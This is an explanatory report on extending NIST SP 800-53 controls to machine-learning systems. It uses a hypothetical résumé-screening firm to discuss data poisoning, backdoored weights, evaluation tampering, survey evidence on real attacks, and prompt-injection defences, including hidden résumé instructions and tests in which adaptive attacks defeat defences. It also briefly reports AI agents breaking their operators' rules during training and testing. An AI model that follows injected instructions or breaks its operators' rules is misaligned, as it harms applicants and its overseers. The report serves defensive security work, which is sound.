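The moderate baseline does not require developers to do threat modelling, so NIST adds the enhancement **SA-11(02)** for training and deployment. NIST wants developers to keep their understanding of the threats up to date and to track vulnerabilities in the model, the datasets and the tools.

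It also assumes that the methods are consistent whether the organisation, a separate group within it or an outside vendor develops the system. A large customer can require this by contract. The screening firm has no contract with its model's publisher, so it can't require a threat model for the original training. It can only analyse what it received and record the rest as residual risk.

### How far the examples go

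All eleven examples add to the control's discussion text. Only RA-05 also sets a parameter, and none changes a requirement. The overlay therefore adds very little that an auditor could insist on for the five controls already in the baseline. For example, the firm could share one account between training and serving, explain why it considers this necessary, and claim to meet AC-06 as written. The six added enhancements are stronger because their requirements are new to the organisation.

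Following some of the discussions would still take substantial work. For CM-02, NIST includes machine learning libraries, data pipelines and model settings in the "baseline configuration", which means the approved record of a system's components and settings, not the security baseline. For SA-15(01), NIST expects organisations not to deploy a model that misses their own quality metrics. The discussion of SC-05(03) includes an unusual threat, in which a system overloads itself through uncontrolled updates to its model.

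NIST applies SC-07(10) to deployment and maintenance but not to training, because ordinary IT methods may prevent leaks during development and leaks at that stage may do less harm. The second assumption is questionable. At the screening firm, the training environment holds every past application in one place, along with interview notes and the new weights. A leak from there would be worse than one from the model server, which needs only the weights and the application it is scoring. The firm should apply the control to both the training environment and the model server.

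The third step of the method, tailoring to the use case, is also less developed than it sounds. NIST's two use cases for predictive AI are the recruitment system and a system that predicts equipment failures from sensor readings and issues maintenance work orders. There is no mention of résumés or sensors in the eleven discussions.

The difference matters for SI-10(05), one of the 48 controls that NIST only names. It restricts inputs to trusted sources and approved formats. A factory can do this because it knows which sensors it installed. A careers site can limit uploads to PDF files, but it can't limit applications to people it trusts. NIST expects organisations to refine the controls for their own systems, so they have to do much of the third step themselves.

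### A draft that keeps slipping

The overlay is well behind schedule. In its FAQ, NIST said it aimed to release a first public draft early in fiscal year 2026, which began in October 2025. The January outline moved the target to between April and June 2026. In May, Pillitteri expected the draft that summer and a draft for agents by early autumn, according to Washington Technology.

As of 2 December 2026, NIST's project page for *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* listed no public draft. Its latest entry, from October, only explained the new name, which followed an executive order telling departments and agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence". NIST plans to finish the series in 2027 if it has the resources, so firms that need controls before then have to work from the outline.

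NIST says the overlays are voluntary, and an organisation can adopt as many or as few of the suggestions as it likes. But SP 800-53, the catalogue they are based on, can be compulsory. Mondaq's *A New Framework For AI Data Center Security* says that US procurement rules and FedRAMP, the government's approval programme for cloud services, require contractors to implement SP 800-53. It adds that NIST's security publications have often become part of what regulators expect. The overlays could become compulsory in the same way.

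### Other ways to add the controls

In 2024, NIST also published SP 800-218A, which supplements its secure software development framework with guidance for organisations that build AI models. It adds six tasks to the 42 in version 1.1 of the framework. Three of them form a new practice of checking data before use, in which developers analyse the data for signs of poisoning, bias and tampering, track its provenance, and include adversarial examples in training and testing. Two more are to protect the training data and the model weights from unauthorised access and changes. The last is to monitor the development environment continuously for suspicious activity. SP 800-218A also adds advice about AI to many of the existing tasks.

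The practices in SP 800-218A suit a firm that organises its security work around its developers, while the SP 800-53 overlays suit one that organises it around systems and audits. NIST wants to map SP 800-53 controls to the SP 800-218A practices, but will do so only if it has the resources.

A third NIST project, the *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), starts from the desired outcomes in the agency's general Cybersecurity Framework. An outcome might be that a firm detects unusual activity, and the firm decides how to do that. The profile's preliminary draft also covers using AI to improve an organisation's defences, which the overlays leave out.

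RAND's 2026 guide sets out its own baseline controls and adds further controls for particular phases of a system's life. Including a baseline should make the guide easier to use for a firm that has never adopted one.

The European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, uses three layers in its 2023 framework of good practices for AI. The bottom layer covers the security of ordinary computing infrastructure, the middle one covers what is specific to AI, and the top one covers what is specific to a sector, such as energy or health. The top layer is useful because the same model can need different protection in a hospital and in a shop. For the screening firm, it could cover the risk of unfair hiring decisions, which a generic list of AI attacks would not include.

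The UK government's January 2025 code of practice for the cyber security of AI has 13 principles. Several apply to AI systems ordinary security practices such as protecting infrastructure, securing the supply chain and installing updates. The European standards body ETSI turned the code into a technical specification in 2025 and then into a European Standard, EN 304 223.

The UK code and the ETSI standard both cover the end of a system's life, when its owner has to dispose of the data and the model. NIST's three stages of training, deployment and maintenance do not include disposal. When the screening firm replaces a model, the old weights may still reveal something about past applicants, so the firm needs a rule for deleting them, including from backups.

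| Design | What should already be in place | Binding? |
|---|---|---|
| NIST's overlay for predictive AI | A risk management process, a security programme and the moderate baseline | No, though SP 800-53 binds some contractors |
| SP 800-218A | The practices of the secure software development framework | No |
| NIST's Cybersecurity Framework profile | A programme organised by the framework's outcomes, to get the most from it | No |
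| RAND's 2026 guide | Less, because it has its own baseline controls | No, as RAND is not a regulator |
| ENISA's three layers | Ordinary infrastructure security, which forms the bottom layer | No |
| UK code of practice | Less, because it restates many ordinary controls | No |
| ETSI EN 304 223 | The same as the UK code | Not by itself, but a contract or law can require it |

All of these documents keep ordinary security and add to it. They differ mainly in whether they spell out the ordinary part or assume it. A government contractor with a moderate baseline would get more from NIST's overlay, because it shows what changes in controls the contractor already has. A small firm without a baseline would do better to start with the UK code, because using an overlay without the underlying controls would give it false confidence.

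A firm that rents its servers still needs all of this. Mondaq describes a NIST draft on AI data centres that divides responsibility for security among the operator, tenants and model owners. If the screening firm rents a server, it is both a tenant and a model owner, so it has to find out which controls the operator provides.

### An overlay for the screening firm

The table illustrates NIST's method by applying it to one threat at each build step, but it is not part of NIST's outline. NIST marks every control in the third column as part of the moderate baseline.

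| Build step | Threat | Baseline control | Addition | Residual risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collecting data | The certificate seller pays qualified people to apply | SI-04(02), automated monitoring | An alert when a certificate, school or employer becomes unusually common among interviewed applicants | A seller who sends fewer people |
| Assembling the dataset | A bribed recruiter records false outcomes | AC-06, least privilege | Recruiters can record outcomes only for their own interviews, and a colleague rejudges a random 10% from the notes | A few false outcomes that the sample misses |
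| Fine-tuning | An engineer makes two favoured records count ten times | CM-02, baseline configuration | The approved configuration includes the training settings, starting model and dataset hash, and the platform signs a record of each run | A backdoor already in the downloaded model |
| Evaluation | Someone alters the scorer so that it skips wrong predictions | CM-04, impact analyses | After any change, the scorer must find all 250 mistakes in a stored set of predictions | Hidden behaviour that no test input triggers |
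| Storing and distributing | A model file runs an attacker's code when it opens | RA-05, vulnerability scanning | The firm scans every new file, accepts weights only in SafeTensors format and checks the signature | A backdoor in validly signed weights |
| Serving | An applicant hides an instruction in a résumé | AC-06, least privilege | The model only fills in a form, and a separate program calculates the score | False entries in the form |
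| Retraining | The seller raises the score a little each quarter | CM-04, impact analyses | The firm compares each new model with the previous one and with one from a year earlier | A change slow enough to pass both comparisons |

The firm would also adopt SA-11(02) and use it to produce the second column. The serving row goes beyond the predictive overlay because it covers prompt injection.

The baseline controls help more at some build steps than at others. Ordinary scanning and access rules help a lot with stored model files. In the rows for data collection and retraining, the existing control supplies a procedure, such as sending alerts or reviewing changes, but the firm has to devise the test that would detect the seller.

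Some of the residual risks are easy to estimate. If a bribed recruiter enters 20 false outcomes and each has a 10% chance of being in the sample, the chance that the sample misses all of them is 0.9²⁰, or 12%. With five false outcomes, it is 59%. These figures optimistically assume that the colleague would recognise every false outcome in the sample.

### Setting the alert

A whole overlay entry needs more detail than a row in a table. For the data collection row, NIST's proposed format would give something like this:

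- **Control:** SI-04(02), already in the moderate baseline
- **Phase:** model maintenance, before each retraining
- **Assumption:** the firm can list the certificates, schools and employers of everyone it interviewed
- **Threshold:** an alert when 12 or more people interviewed in a quarter mention the same item
- **Discussion:** a recruiter and an engineer investigate the alert before the records enter the training set
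- **Attacks:** clean-label poisoning (.012) and targeted poisoning (.024)

SI-04(02) is about analysis in near real time, but a quarterly count is enough here because the records do no harm until the firm retrains the model.

The threshold determines how well the control works. In the running example, ten genuine applicants with the certificate reach an interview each year, an average of 2.5 a quarter. If the seller's 50 interviewed applicants arrive evenly over the year, the average rises to 15 a quarter. Suppose the firm tracks 5,000 items, each about as common as the certificate, and their counts vary randomly around their averages (a Poisson distribution).

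| Alert at | Expected false alarms per quarter | Chance of flagging the certificate in a quarter |
|---|---|---|
| 8 mentions | 21 | 98% |
| 12 mentions | 0.06 | 82% |

The higher threshold is better for this firm. It would produce about one false alarm every four years, and the seller would have only about a 0.1% chance of going a year without triggering an alert. With the lower threshold, the real alert would arrive among 21 false ones, and a busy recruiter could easily dismiss it. In practice, either threshold would produce more false alarms than this, because a new course can become popular for innocent reasons.

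The seller can respond by sending 25 applicants instead of 50. The average is then 8.75 mentions a quarter, and the chance of a year without an alert rises to 47%. In the simple model from the section on data threats, 25 applicants would still raise the certificate's score from 0.2 to 0.63, compared with 0.7 for all 50.

A lower threshold would help but raise more false alarms. The firm would do better to add a second control at the evaluation step, using the earlier test of inserting the certificate into ordinary résumés. That test could catch the seller no matter how few applicants the scheme involved.

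## Which threats have been observed, and what practitioners guard against

The alert for suspicious certificates would take up recruiters' time every quarter, and the scheme it guards against is hypothetical. Before adopting such controls, the screening firm would want to know which attacks people actually carry out.

### Possible, demonstrated and observed threats

A threat is possible if researchers have made it work in a laboratory, usually on their own model. It is demonstrated if they have made it work on a real product, and observed if an actual attacker has used it.

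| Evidence | Example | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Possible | 250 planted documents gave researchers' own models a backdoor | Whether an attacker could get the documents into someone else's training data |
| Demonstrated | Researchers evaded Proofpoint's email protection | Whether a criminal would find it worth the effort |
| Observed | Criminals cropped and blurred phishing pages to fool a detector | How often it happens, and to whom |

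Some attacks fall between two levels. For example, the researchers who bought expired domains recorded real downloads from real datasets, but they poisoned only their own copy of the images.

*You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) gives reasons why the supposedly real-world cases in ATLAS may not show a real risk. In some, the attack would not have achieved what a real attacker wants. In others, academics attacked a production system without malice, and it is unclear who else would want to. These are good reasons to rank such cases lower, but not to drop them, because an academic may not think of a real attacker's motive, such as that of someone who sells certificates.

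### How a mixed catalogue misleads

A catalogue includes an attack only if someone notices it and makes it public. If there are N attacks of some kind, victims notice a share d of them, and a share p of those become public, the number of entries is

R = N × d × p

A firm that sets its priorities by counting entries in a threat catalogue can give a common attack the same weight as one that only researchers have tried. Suppose insiders falsify training labels 200 times, their employers notice one case in ten, and one in twenty of those becomes public. The catalogue gains 200 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 1 entry. It also gains one entry when a research team publishes an attack that nobody else has tried. The rates are invented, but researchers do notice all their own attacks and have good reason to publish the successful ones.

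### An analysis of 89 scenarios

Tidjon and Khomh (2022), in *Threat Assessment in Machine Learning based Systems*, analysed what they call 89 real-world attack scenarios. They used the 15 case studies then in ATLAS, 14 academic papers, and 60 reports from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of harm involving AI. They found the 60 reports by searching for "attack" between 2018 and 2022. Only 13 of these involved a recognisable tactic, and merging similar reports left eight.

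Few of the eight are attacks on a machine learning system. Two are demonstrations of how to mislead Tesla's Autopilot. Four are at most threats *from* AI: a propaganda app, a disinformation network, a military drone and a cloned voice used in a $35 million bank fraud. The theft of $50 million from the DAO, an investment fund run by code on a blockchain, was not an attack on a model. In the last, poachers got past a wildlife park's high-tech security and killed four rhinos, and this is the only case in which someone who meant harm may have defeated a learning system.

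The most common tactic was "ML attack staging", which covers preparations such as training a substitute model or crafting a misleading input. It occurred 30 times, but 14 of those were in the academic papers, so the count partly reflects what academics choose to study.

In six of the 15 ATLAS cases, the attacker had to gain initial access to the target, a step that none of the 14 papers includes. Microsoft's test of its own Azure service combined a conventional intrusion with a machine learning attack. The testers entered the internal network with valid accounts, found the training data and the model file, and then crafted inputs to disrupt the service. Better control of those accounts might have stopped them before they used any machine learning techniques.

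Tidjon and Khomh also searched 854 machine learning software projects for CVE numbers, which identify publicly known software flaws. They found 226, from 20 projects. All the types of flaw they list, such as buffer overflows and denial of service, also occur in ordinary software. Many of the flaws came from general-purpose components. In TensorFlow, for example, 17 came from the file-transfer software curl and 16 from the database sqlite.

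That does not make ordinary flaws the greater danger. A CVE number identifies a flaw in a particular piece of software, so a poisoned set of job applications would not get one, however much harm it did.

More recent counts do not show what share of attacks began with an ordinary weakness either. ATLAS has grown since then, but its case studies still include researchers' work. The 2026 scan of Hugging Face for malicious models counted files rather than victims. The attackers who targeted LiteLLM and Hugging Face users that year relied on malware, impersonation and stolen tokens, but a few well-publicised cases cannot establish that share.

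### Whether real attackers compute gradients

Much of the academic work on evasion relies on gradients. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) argues that actual attackers use simple tactics, and that security teams have therefore not prioritised defences against the academic attacks.

They first searched the AI Incident Database and found no real incident caused by an adversarial example, an input crafted to fool a model. They then examined the commercial phishing detector from the previous table. In July 2022 alone, the detector gave uncertain results for 9,000 samples, the vast majority of which were unlike anything in its training data. They found the 100 altered pages by looking more closely at some of the rest, and the tricks in those pages were decades old.

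A second case study describes Facebook's spam detection, which combines machine learning with other methods in several layers. The first layers are meant to block large-scale attacks, including those that send many queries to learn how the system works. Few events reach the last layer, where deep learning is most useful. The system's response is delayed and reflects several layers, so a spammer can't easily tell what the model decided and would have to do more than attack the model to succeed.

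The third case study is a 2021 competition to get phishing pages past a detector with as few queries as possible. The winning team used 320 queries but submitted last, while the third-place team used 608 and submitted first. Both relied only on their knowledge of phishing. An attacker short of time might prefer the third-place method, even though it scores worse on the usual academic measure, the number of queries.

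Apruzzese and colleagues also reviewed 1,549 papers from four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021. They classed 88 as work on attacks on machine learning or defences against such attacks. Of those, only three gave a cost in dollars, and none measured the human effort involved.

This evidence supports the claim that attackers can succeed without gradients, but not the stronger claim in the title. The phishing study could not count pages that fooled the detector completely, which are the ones a skilled attacker would produce. Apruzzese and colleagues concede this, writing "We cannot prove it (yet)" on their last slide about the question.

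*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats that there is no concrete evidence of a real attacker using gradients to evade intrusion detection. It cites earlier work by Apruzzese and colleagues for this claim, so it is not independent confirmation. But it adds that outsiders normally can't see a network intrusion detector's weights or send it test queries, which is a reason to expect that the claim still holds.

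Attackers can be dangerous without using gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) tested a gradient-based attack on a detector in commercial use, and suggests that a real attacker might instead try random changes and keep the best one. This would probably take more attempts but could achieve the same result. At the screening firm, an applicant could do something similar by copying phrases from the job advertisement.

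The argument should affect which defences a firm chooses. Apruzzese and colleagues see value in defences that work only against attackers with limited knowledge, because such attackers are more common. By that standard, some defences that researchers have broken with tailored attacks may still be worth using if they are cheap.

### What practitioners have reported

The early surveys are now mostly of historical interest. *Adversarial Machine Learning - Industry Perspectives* (Kumar and colleagues, 2020) surveyed 28 organisations and found that most practitioners had yet to come to terms with attacks on machine learning. Poisoning was their greatest concern. *The Practical Divide between Adversarial ML Research and Security Practice* (Anderson, 2021) cites a survey in which almost 90% of organisations said they were not equipped to protect their models. This is probably the same survey, in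 which case the figure would be 25 of the 28 organisations.

Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, asked 139 practitioners whether anyone had ever circumvented their AI systems. Twenty-four (17.3%) said yes, and the researchers sorted their descriptions as follows:

| What the participant described | Participants |
|---|---|
| An attack on machine learning | 5 |
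| A data breach, probably unrelated to machine learning | 6 |
| Another ordinary attack, such as stolen computing power | 4 |
| Nothing, or too little to tell | 9 |

Of the 15 descriptions clear enough to sort, ten (67%) were of ordinary attacks. Counting the nine unclear answers, the ordinary share would be 42% (10/24) if all nine were about attacks on machine learning, and 79% (19/24) if none were. This range covers only the circumventions that participants described, which were a fraction of those they had seen. The 24 participants had seen at least 70 between them, and eight had seen more than four each.

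Three of the five attacks on machine learning were cases of evasion, but two of these were image recognition errors in autonomous vehicles, which the participants doubted were intentional. The third was in recruitment, where users sent spam to improve their job search. The other two attacks were cases of poisoning. In one, a partner company's employees delayed or sabotaged the labelling of training data because they feared that automation would replace them. Neither the spam nor the sabotage required any mathematics, and the screening firm should take both seriously, since it also receives applications from the public and relies on its recruiters for labels.

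Before naming any attacks, Grosse and colleagues asked participants about their most pressing security challenges. They tagged 52 answers as about data, often too vague to show what the worry was, and 35 as about ordinary security, such as access control. Only 21 were about attacks on machine learning. Seven mentioned poisoning, three evasion and one model stealing. According to *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025), most research on attacks concerns evasion, while practitioners worry most about poisoning and model theft. The 2022 answers fit the worry about poisoning better than the one about model theft.

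Organisations that had experienced a circumvention, expected one, or had used machine learning for longer had more protective measures. Organisation size made no significant difference. Participants who dismissed poisoning or evasion most often said that outsiders couldn't reach the relevant data.

The survey also contained an invented attack, in which altered training data would delete the model. Participants rated it as significantly less relevant than the real attacks, but some still reported high concern. Such ratings therefore include some guesswork, and descriptions of what people have seen are better evidence.

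### What outsiders can reach

A later survey by Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023), avoided the problem of unnoticed attacks by asking about access. It asked 271 practitioners between April and July 2023 what outsiders could see, change or query, and compared the answers with the assumptions in published attacks.

In 32.8% of cases, outsiders could query the model and see its outputs but had no access to its weights or training data. In another 25.1%, they had no access to any of these. Only 4.1% of participants allowed the access needed for an evasion attack that uses the model's weights, while 34.6% allowed the access needed for one that doesn't. This supports Apruzzese and colleagues, because an attacker can't compute a model's exact gradients without its weights.

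| Queries an outsider can send | Participants | Evasion papers that need this many | Model-stealing papers that need this many |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.5% | – | – |
| Fewer than 100 | 15.5% | 2 | 5 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 4.8% | 8 | 9 |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 7.4% | 1 | 16 |
| More than 100,000 | 1.1% | 0 | 10 |
| Unlimited | 15.6% | – | – |

The remaining 19.1% did not answer. Grosse and colleagues conclude that research assumes too much access, because most evasion papers fall in a range that few participants reported. The mismatch is real, but it is smaller than a row-by-row comparison suggests, because an attack that needs 500 queries also works on a system that allows more. By the last three rows combined, at least 24.1% of participants would have allowed such an attack.

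Of 16 poisoning papers in an earlier review, 13 altered 10% to 30% of the training data and the other three altered more. Only 6.6% of participants said that outsiders could access their training data directly, but many used some data from public sources. An attack that needs to alter 5% of the data could affect up to 40.6% of participants' systems through those sources.

These questions could easily miss the screening firm. Its manager might truthfully say that outsiders can't access the training data and that none of it comes from public sources, even though applicants wrote every résumé in it. Grosse and colleagues acknowledge that participants could only report routes they knew about and that the real threat may be greater.

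The survey also found that 48.1% of participants fine-tuned third-party models, as the screening firm does, while 12 of 32 backdoor papers studied that situation. Participants who knew more about AI security did not report giving outsiders less access, which suggests that business needs influenced access more than security did.

### Which conclusions hold up

The five attacks on machine learning reported in the 2022 survey correspond to 3.6% of participants. If victims notice only one attack in five, the real figure would be 18%. Selective reporting could bias the result in either direction. One person declined to take part because of confidentiality, and nine others because they lacked knowledge or exposure, or thought the topic irrelevant to their work. The sample was not random, and even if it had been, the margin of error would have run from about 1.5% to 8%.

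The evidence also mostly predates the widespread use of language models. None of these surveys asked about prompt injection. The 2023 survey left out people who worked only with products such as ChatGPT, and Tidjon and Khomh's data end in 2022. *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (2026) still uses the survey of 28 organisations as a starting point for its own interviews. The 2026 incidents in which AI agents broke their operators' rules during training and testing fit none of the older categories. A 2022 ranking of threats is therefore a poor guide to which threats should most concern a firm with a language model today.

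Findings that an attack has happened are more reliable than findings that none has, because unnoticed attacks can't make them false. Attackers have stolen passwords through malicious packages, fooled detectors with simple tricks and flooded systems with spam, and labellers have sabotaged the data of at least one company. The screening firm therefore has good reason to start by protecting its accounts, its software libraries and the outcome records that its staff enter. It also has good reason to expect manipulation by applicants who know nothing about machine learning, and prompt injection makes such manipulation easier.

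The lack of recorded cases is much weaker evidence. Suppose a test for the certificate scheme costs $1,000 a year and would prevent a $200,000 loss. The test is worth paying for if the scheme has more than a 0.5% chance of happening in a given year. Even if none of 139 randomly chosen firms had seen such a scheme in the past year, and every firm would have noticed one, the true rate could still be about 2%. The firm would do better to base its decision on what it knows about its own system, which anyone can apply to and which is retrained on the results.

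## Can machine learning security be only an addition to software security?

The documents that add machine learning controls to a baseline all keep ordinary security. The screening firm also needs to know whether the combination is enough for a language model that reads strangers' résumés. The argument that it is enough has four premises:

1. A model runs on ordinary software, so an ordinary breach can defeat it.
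2. Controls specific to machine learning therefore fail without ordinary ones.
3. An organisation can meet each new threat by adjusting an existing control or adding one.
4. Organisations that build models already have the baseline.

The first two support a weak conclusion, that ordinary security is necessary. The strong conclusion, that ordinary security plus additions is sufficient, needs all four. Here "sufficient" means that the owner can accept the residual risk and the system still does its job. It doesn't mean that no attack ever works, since no login page meets that standard. If the system didn't have to keep doing its job, the claim would be trivial, because a firm can always stop prompt injection by switching the model off.

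Microsoft and NIST both support the weak conclusion. Marshall and colleagues consider it easier to break into the software beneath a model than to attack the learning. NIST calls the security of AI systems "closely intertwined" with the security of their infrastructure. Its concept paper for the overlays, quoted in Campus Technology's *NIST Proposes New Cybersecurity Guidelines for AI Systems* (2025), describes the risks as "distinct from traditional software" but starts from familiar controls. Neither organisation claims that additions will always be enough. In its January outline, NIST asked reviewers to suggest controls that its catalogue lacks.

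### A stolen password, a poisoned page and an altered sign

Suppose a thief uses an engineer's cloud password to copy the screening firm's weights. This is an ordinary breach, and requiring a second proof of identity at login might have prevented it. It also defeats several machine learning controls. For example, the limit on applications per person no longer matters, because the thief can send the copied model 1,000 queries in an afternoon.

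Differential privacy is an exception because it still works after the theft, limiting what anyone can learn about one applicant from the finished weights. The premise that machine learning controls fail without ordinary ones is therefore slightly too strong, although an intruder who reached the training code earlier could have turned differential privacy off.

Marshall and colleagues illustrate the poisoned page with a company that trains a model on oil futures data from a well-known website. An attacker breaks into the website and changes the data. The company could have every control in the baseline and still train on false prices, because the flaw is in someone else's software. An attacker can also poison data without exploiting a software flaw, by buying an expired domain that used to host it.

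The company could compare the prices with a second supplier's and hold back any that differ. This check is easy to add and would probably work. It doesn't help with most pages in a general web crawl, because no second source shows what they should contain. The screening firm has no way to check the pages its downloaded model was trained on.

In the third case, also from Marshall and colleagues, someone shines light of a certain colour on a stop sign and a self-driving car no longer recognises it. The attacker doesn't need an account or access to a computer, so passwords, encryption and software updates don't prevent the attack. The manufacturer could train the classifier on altered signs, but Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025) say in *From Firewalls to Frontiers* that more than a decade of research has brought little progress on such attacks.

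A map of known stop signs may help more than a better classifier. Suppose the classifier misses 60% of altered signs and the map lacks 2% of all signs. If the two failures are independent and the altered signs are chosen at random, the car misses 1.2% of them. But an attacker can choose a sign the map lacks, such as a temporary one at roadworks, and the car will then miss it 60% of the time.

### No faulty line to patch

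A developer can fix a login page that accepts unlimited attempts by changing a few lines of code, then test the result. A model's bad answer is harder to fix because it comes from many weights together, and usually nobody knows which ones to edit.

It can also be hard to tell whether a system has a vulnerability. *Securing the AI Agent* (2026) argues that AI systems "differ fundamentally" from traditional software, partly because different kinds of weakness need different kinds of proof. A tester can show with one request that a model server doesn't require a password. But if a model follows instructions injected into résumés 0.3% of the time, a test with 1,000 such résumés has a 5% chance of finding no failures. If the test does find a few, the firm still has to decide what failure rate is acceptable.

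Retraining can repair some learned behaviour. If the screening firm discovers the certificate scheme, it can remove the seller's records, retrain the model and check that the certificate no longer raises a score. But retraining changes many weights at once, so a new repair may undo an earlier one.

*Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026) treats finding, repairing and rechecking flaws as still necessary, and gives three conditions that would make it sufficient. Testing has to keep reaching attacks that nobody has dealt with, developers have to repair the flaws that testers report, and earlier repairs have to last. Suppose the screening firm has repaired 200 flaws, and each has an independent 1% chance of returning whenever the model is retrained. The chance that all 200 repairs survive one retraining is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%. The firm should therefore repeat all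 its old tests after every retraining, as software teams do after changing their code.

Finding the remaining attacks is harder. In the prompt injection competition described earlier, Dziemian and colleagues found that the number of successful attacks on every model rose roughly in line with the number of attempts, with no sign that participants were running out of successful attacks. However, the competition did not test repairs, so it can't show how quickly a developer would have made progress by fixing each weakness.

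Ordinary security also has flaws that nobody can fully patch. Sinha and colleagues cite Spectre, a class of flaws in modern processors, and the Border Gateway Protocol, which internet networks use to exchange routing information. Defenders block the known attacks where they can, make new ones harder to carry out and add other layers of protection. Sinha and colleagues recommend the same approach for AI.

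These examples show that people can use a system safely enough even if one part of it has a permanent weakness. But such cases are exceptions in ordinary security, where small code changes fix many flaws. Many of the best-known weaknesses in AI have no known fix, so a security team that spends most of its time on patches would have to spend much more of it on limiting damage.

Companies that sell AI products have not settled whether their existing procedures for reporting flaws are adequate. According to *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025), some simply add these products to their existing policy. These companies are more likely to accept a report that names the security property an attack violates than one that describes a "jailbreak", a prompt that gets a model to break its rules. If a résumé made the screening firm's assistant email other applicants' files to a stranger,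 the company could accept a report of a breach of confidentiality but might reject one saying that the résumé made the model ignore its instructions.

### Why the comparison with SQL injection fails

SQL is a language for giving commands to databases. Suppose the screening firm's recruiters search for applicants by name, and a careless program pastes whatever they type into this command:

`SELECT * FROM applicants WHERE name = '...'`

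If someone types `x' OR '1'='1`, the first quotation mark ends the name early and the rest becomes part of the command. One always equals one, so the database returns every applicant. A parameterised query prevents this by leaving a blank in the command and sending the name separately. The database then looks for an applicant called `x' OR '1'='1` and finds nobody. This protection doesn't depend on recognising an attack, so it also stops versions that nobody has thought of yet.

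Language models have no equivalent of the fix for SQL injection. In a post from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C writes that current models "simply do not enforce a security boundary between instructions and data inside a prompt". He calls the comparison between prompt injection and SQL injection dangerous because experienced web developers may expect a similar fix and do too little to limit the damage.

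*Securing AI Agents Against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) adds that models blur the line between instructions and data by design, because this lets them reason flexibly. A résumé has to influence the score a model gives it, so removing that influence would remove the weakness but also make the product useless.

David C fears that prompt injection will cause a wave of breaches like the one from SQL injection. He recalls that SQL injection was first described in the 1990s and peaked around 2010, and that it took a decade of compromises and data leaks to bring better defaults.

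Tests of the available defences support his caution. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks, including carefully worded prompts, extra training and filters that look for attacks. The attack success rates originally reported for most of these defences were near zero, but attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. The original tests had often used fixed collections of old attacks.

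Nasr and colleagues assumed attackers with plenty of computing power, so their attack success rates don't predict how often an ordinary applicant would succeed. They think filters are still worth having because they block some unsophisticated attacks. But a firm can't rely on any of the 12 defences the way it relies on a parameterised query.

An extra defence can weaken a system. *Your Agent is More Brittle Than You Think* (2026) found that several defences introduced distractions that made agents more likely to follow injected instructions. The screening firm should therefore retest the whole system after adding each defence.

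### Designs that contain a deceived model

In an ordinary system, a developer can fix the confused deputy problem, where a privileged program acts for someone with less access. David C describes a language model as an "inherently confusable deputy" and wants ordinary software, not the model, to limit what the system can do. He says the task may not suit a language model if the owner can't tolerate the remaining risk.

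*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) gives the rule that after a model reads untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any action with harmful consequences. The paper describes six designs that follow this rule to different degrees.

| Design | How it works | What an attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model chooses from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Get it to choose the wrong action from the list |
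| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of actions before reading outside text | Change the content of a planned action, such as the body of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate copy of the model reads each document and returns only a number or category | Get the wrong number for that document |
| Dual model | One model uses tools but never sees outside text, while another reads the text but has no tools | Get the reading model to return false values |
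| Code, then execute | The model writes a program in advance, and the program calls the tools and any reading models | Feed false values to the program |
| Context minimisation | The system removes the user's request before the model writes its answer | Distort whatever the system keeps from the request |

For example, a recruiter might ask an assistant to email tomorrow's interview schedule to a manager. Under "plan, then execute", before opening the calendar, the assistant commits to reading it and sending one email to that manager. An instruction hidden in a calendar entry could then falsify the schedule but couldn't make the assistant send it to anyone else.

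One case study is a résumé screener. If the model reads all the résumés together, one applicant can include an instruction to ignore everyone who worked for a certain company. In a map-reduce design, a separate copy of the model reads each résumé, and an ordinary program ranks the scores. An injected instruction can still raise its author's score but can't lower anyone else's.

The firm might also want a written comparison of the best candidates. Under the dual-model design, a model that is not given the résumés writes a sentence with blanks, such as "Candidate X has Y more years of experience". Other copies of the model find each person's years of experience, and a program does the subtraction. An applicant could still trick one of these copies into reporting 25 years instead of two. Showing the recruiter the résumé passage each number came from would make a false number easier to catch.

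Beurer-Kellner and colleagues play down the remaining risk because an applicant could also raise a score by sending a particularly good-looking résumé. That comparison is only partly convincing, because a recruiter can ask for proof of a degree that an applicant claims but has no claim to check when a hidden instruction causes a score of 100.

The damage can also add up. Suppose 500 people apply for 20 interviews. With separate copies of the model, one successful injection takes one interview from a more deserving applicant. If a working injection spreads online and 20 applicants use it, they could take all 20 interviews. The firm therefore still has to limit how many injections succeed, even though the design limits what each attacker can do.

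In an October 2026 test of containment, *INFUSE* (2026) found that neither of two controls on an agent's privileges clearly reduced successful attacks. The controls were Progent and one modelled on CaMeL, a version of the "code, then execute" design. The test compared five models with and without the controls, and each model faced 200 combinations of attack and task under each control. Progent also cut useful work by 64% to 75% on three of the four models for which this was measured.

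These results are weaker evidence against containment than they look. They apply only to the researchers' own adaptations of the two controls, and nine of the ten comparisons had overlapping margins of error. With 200 trials in each group, the margins would overlap even if the success rate had fallen from 20% to 12%, which would be a worthwhile improvement.

The setting may also matter, because the researchers adapted the controls to agents that use a command line. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out that an assistant allowed only to find and move files could still copy sensitive ones to a public drive. Removing other commands won't stop an attack that uses the same commands as the task. The screening firm's form-filling model needs no commands, so its owner can contain it much more tightly.

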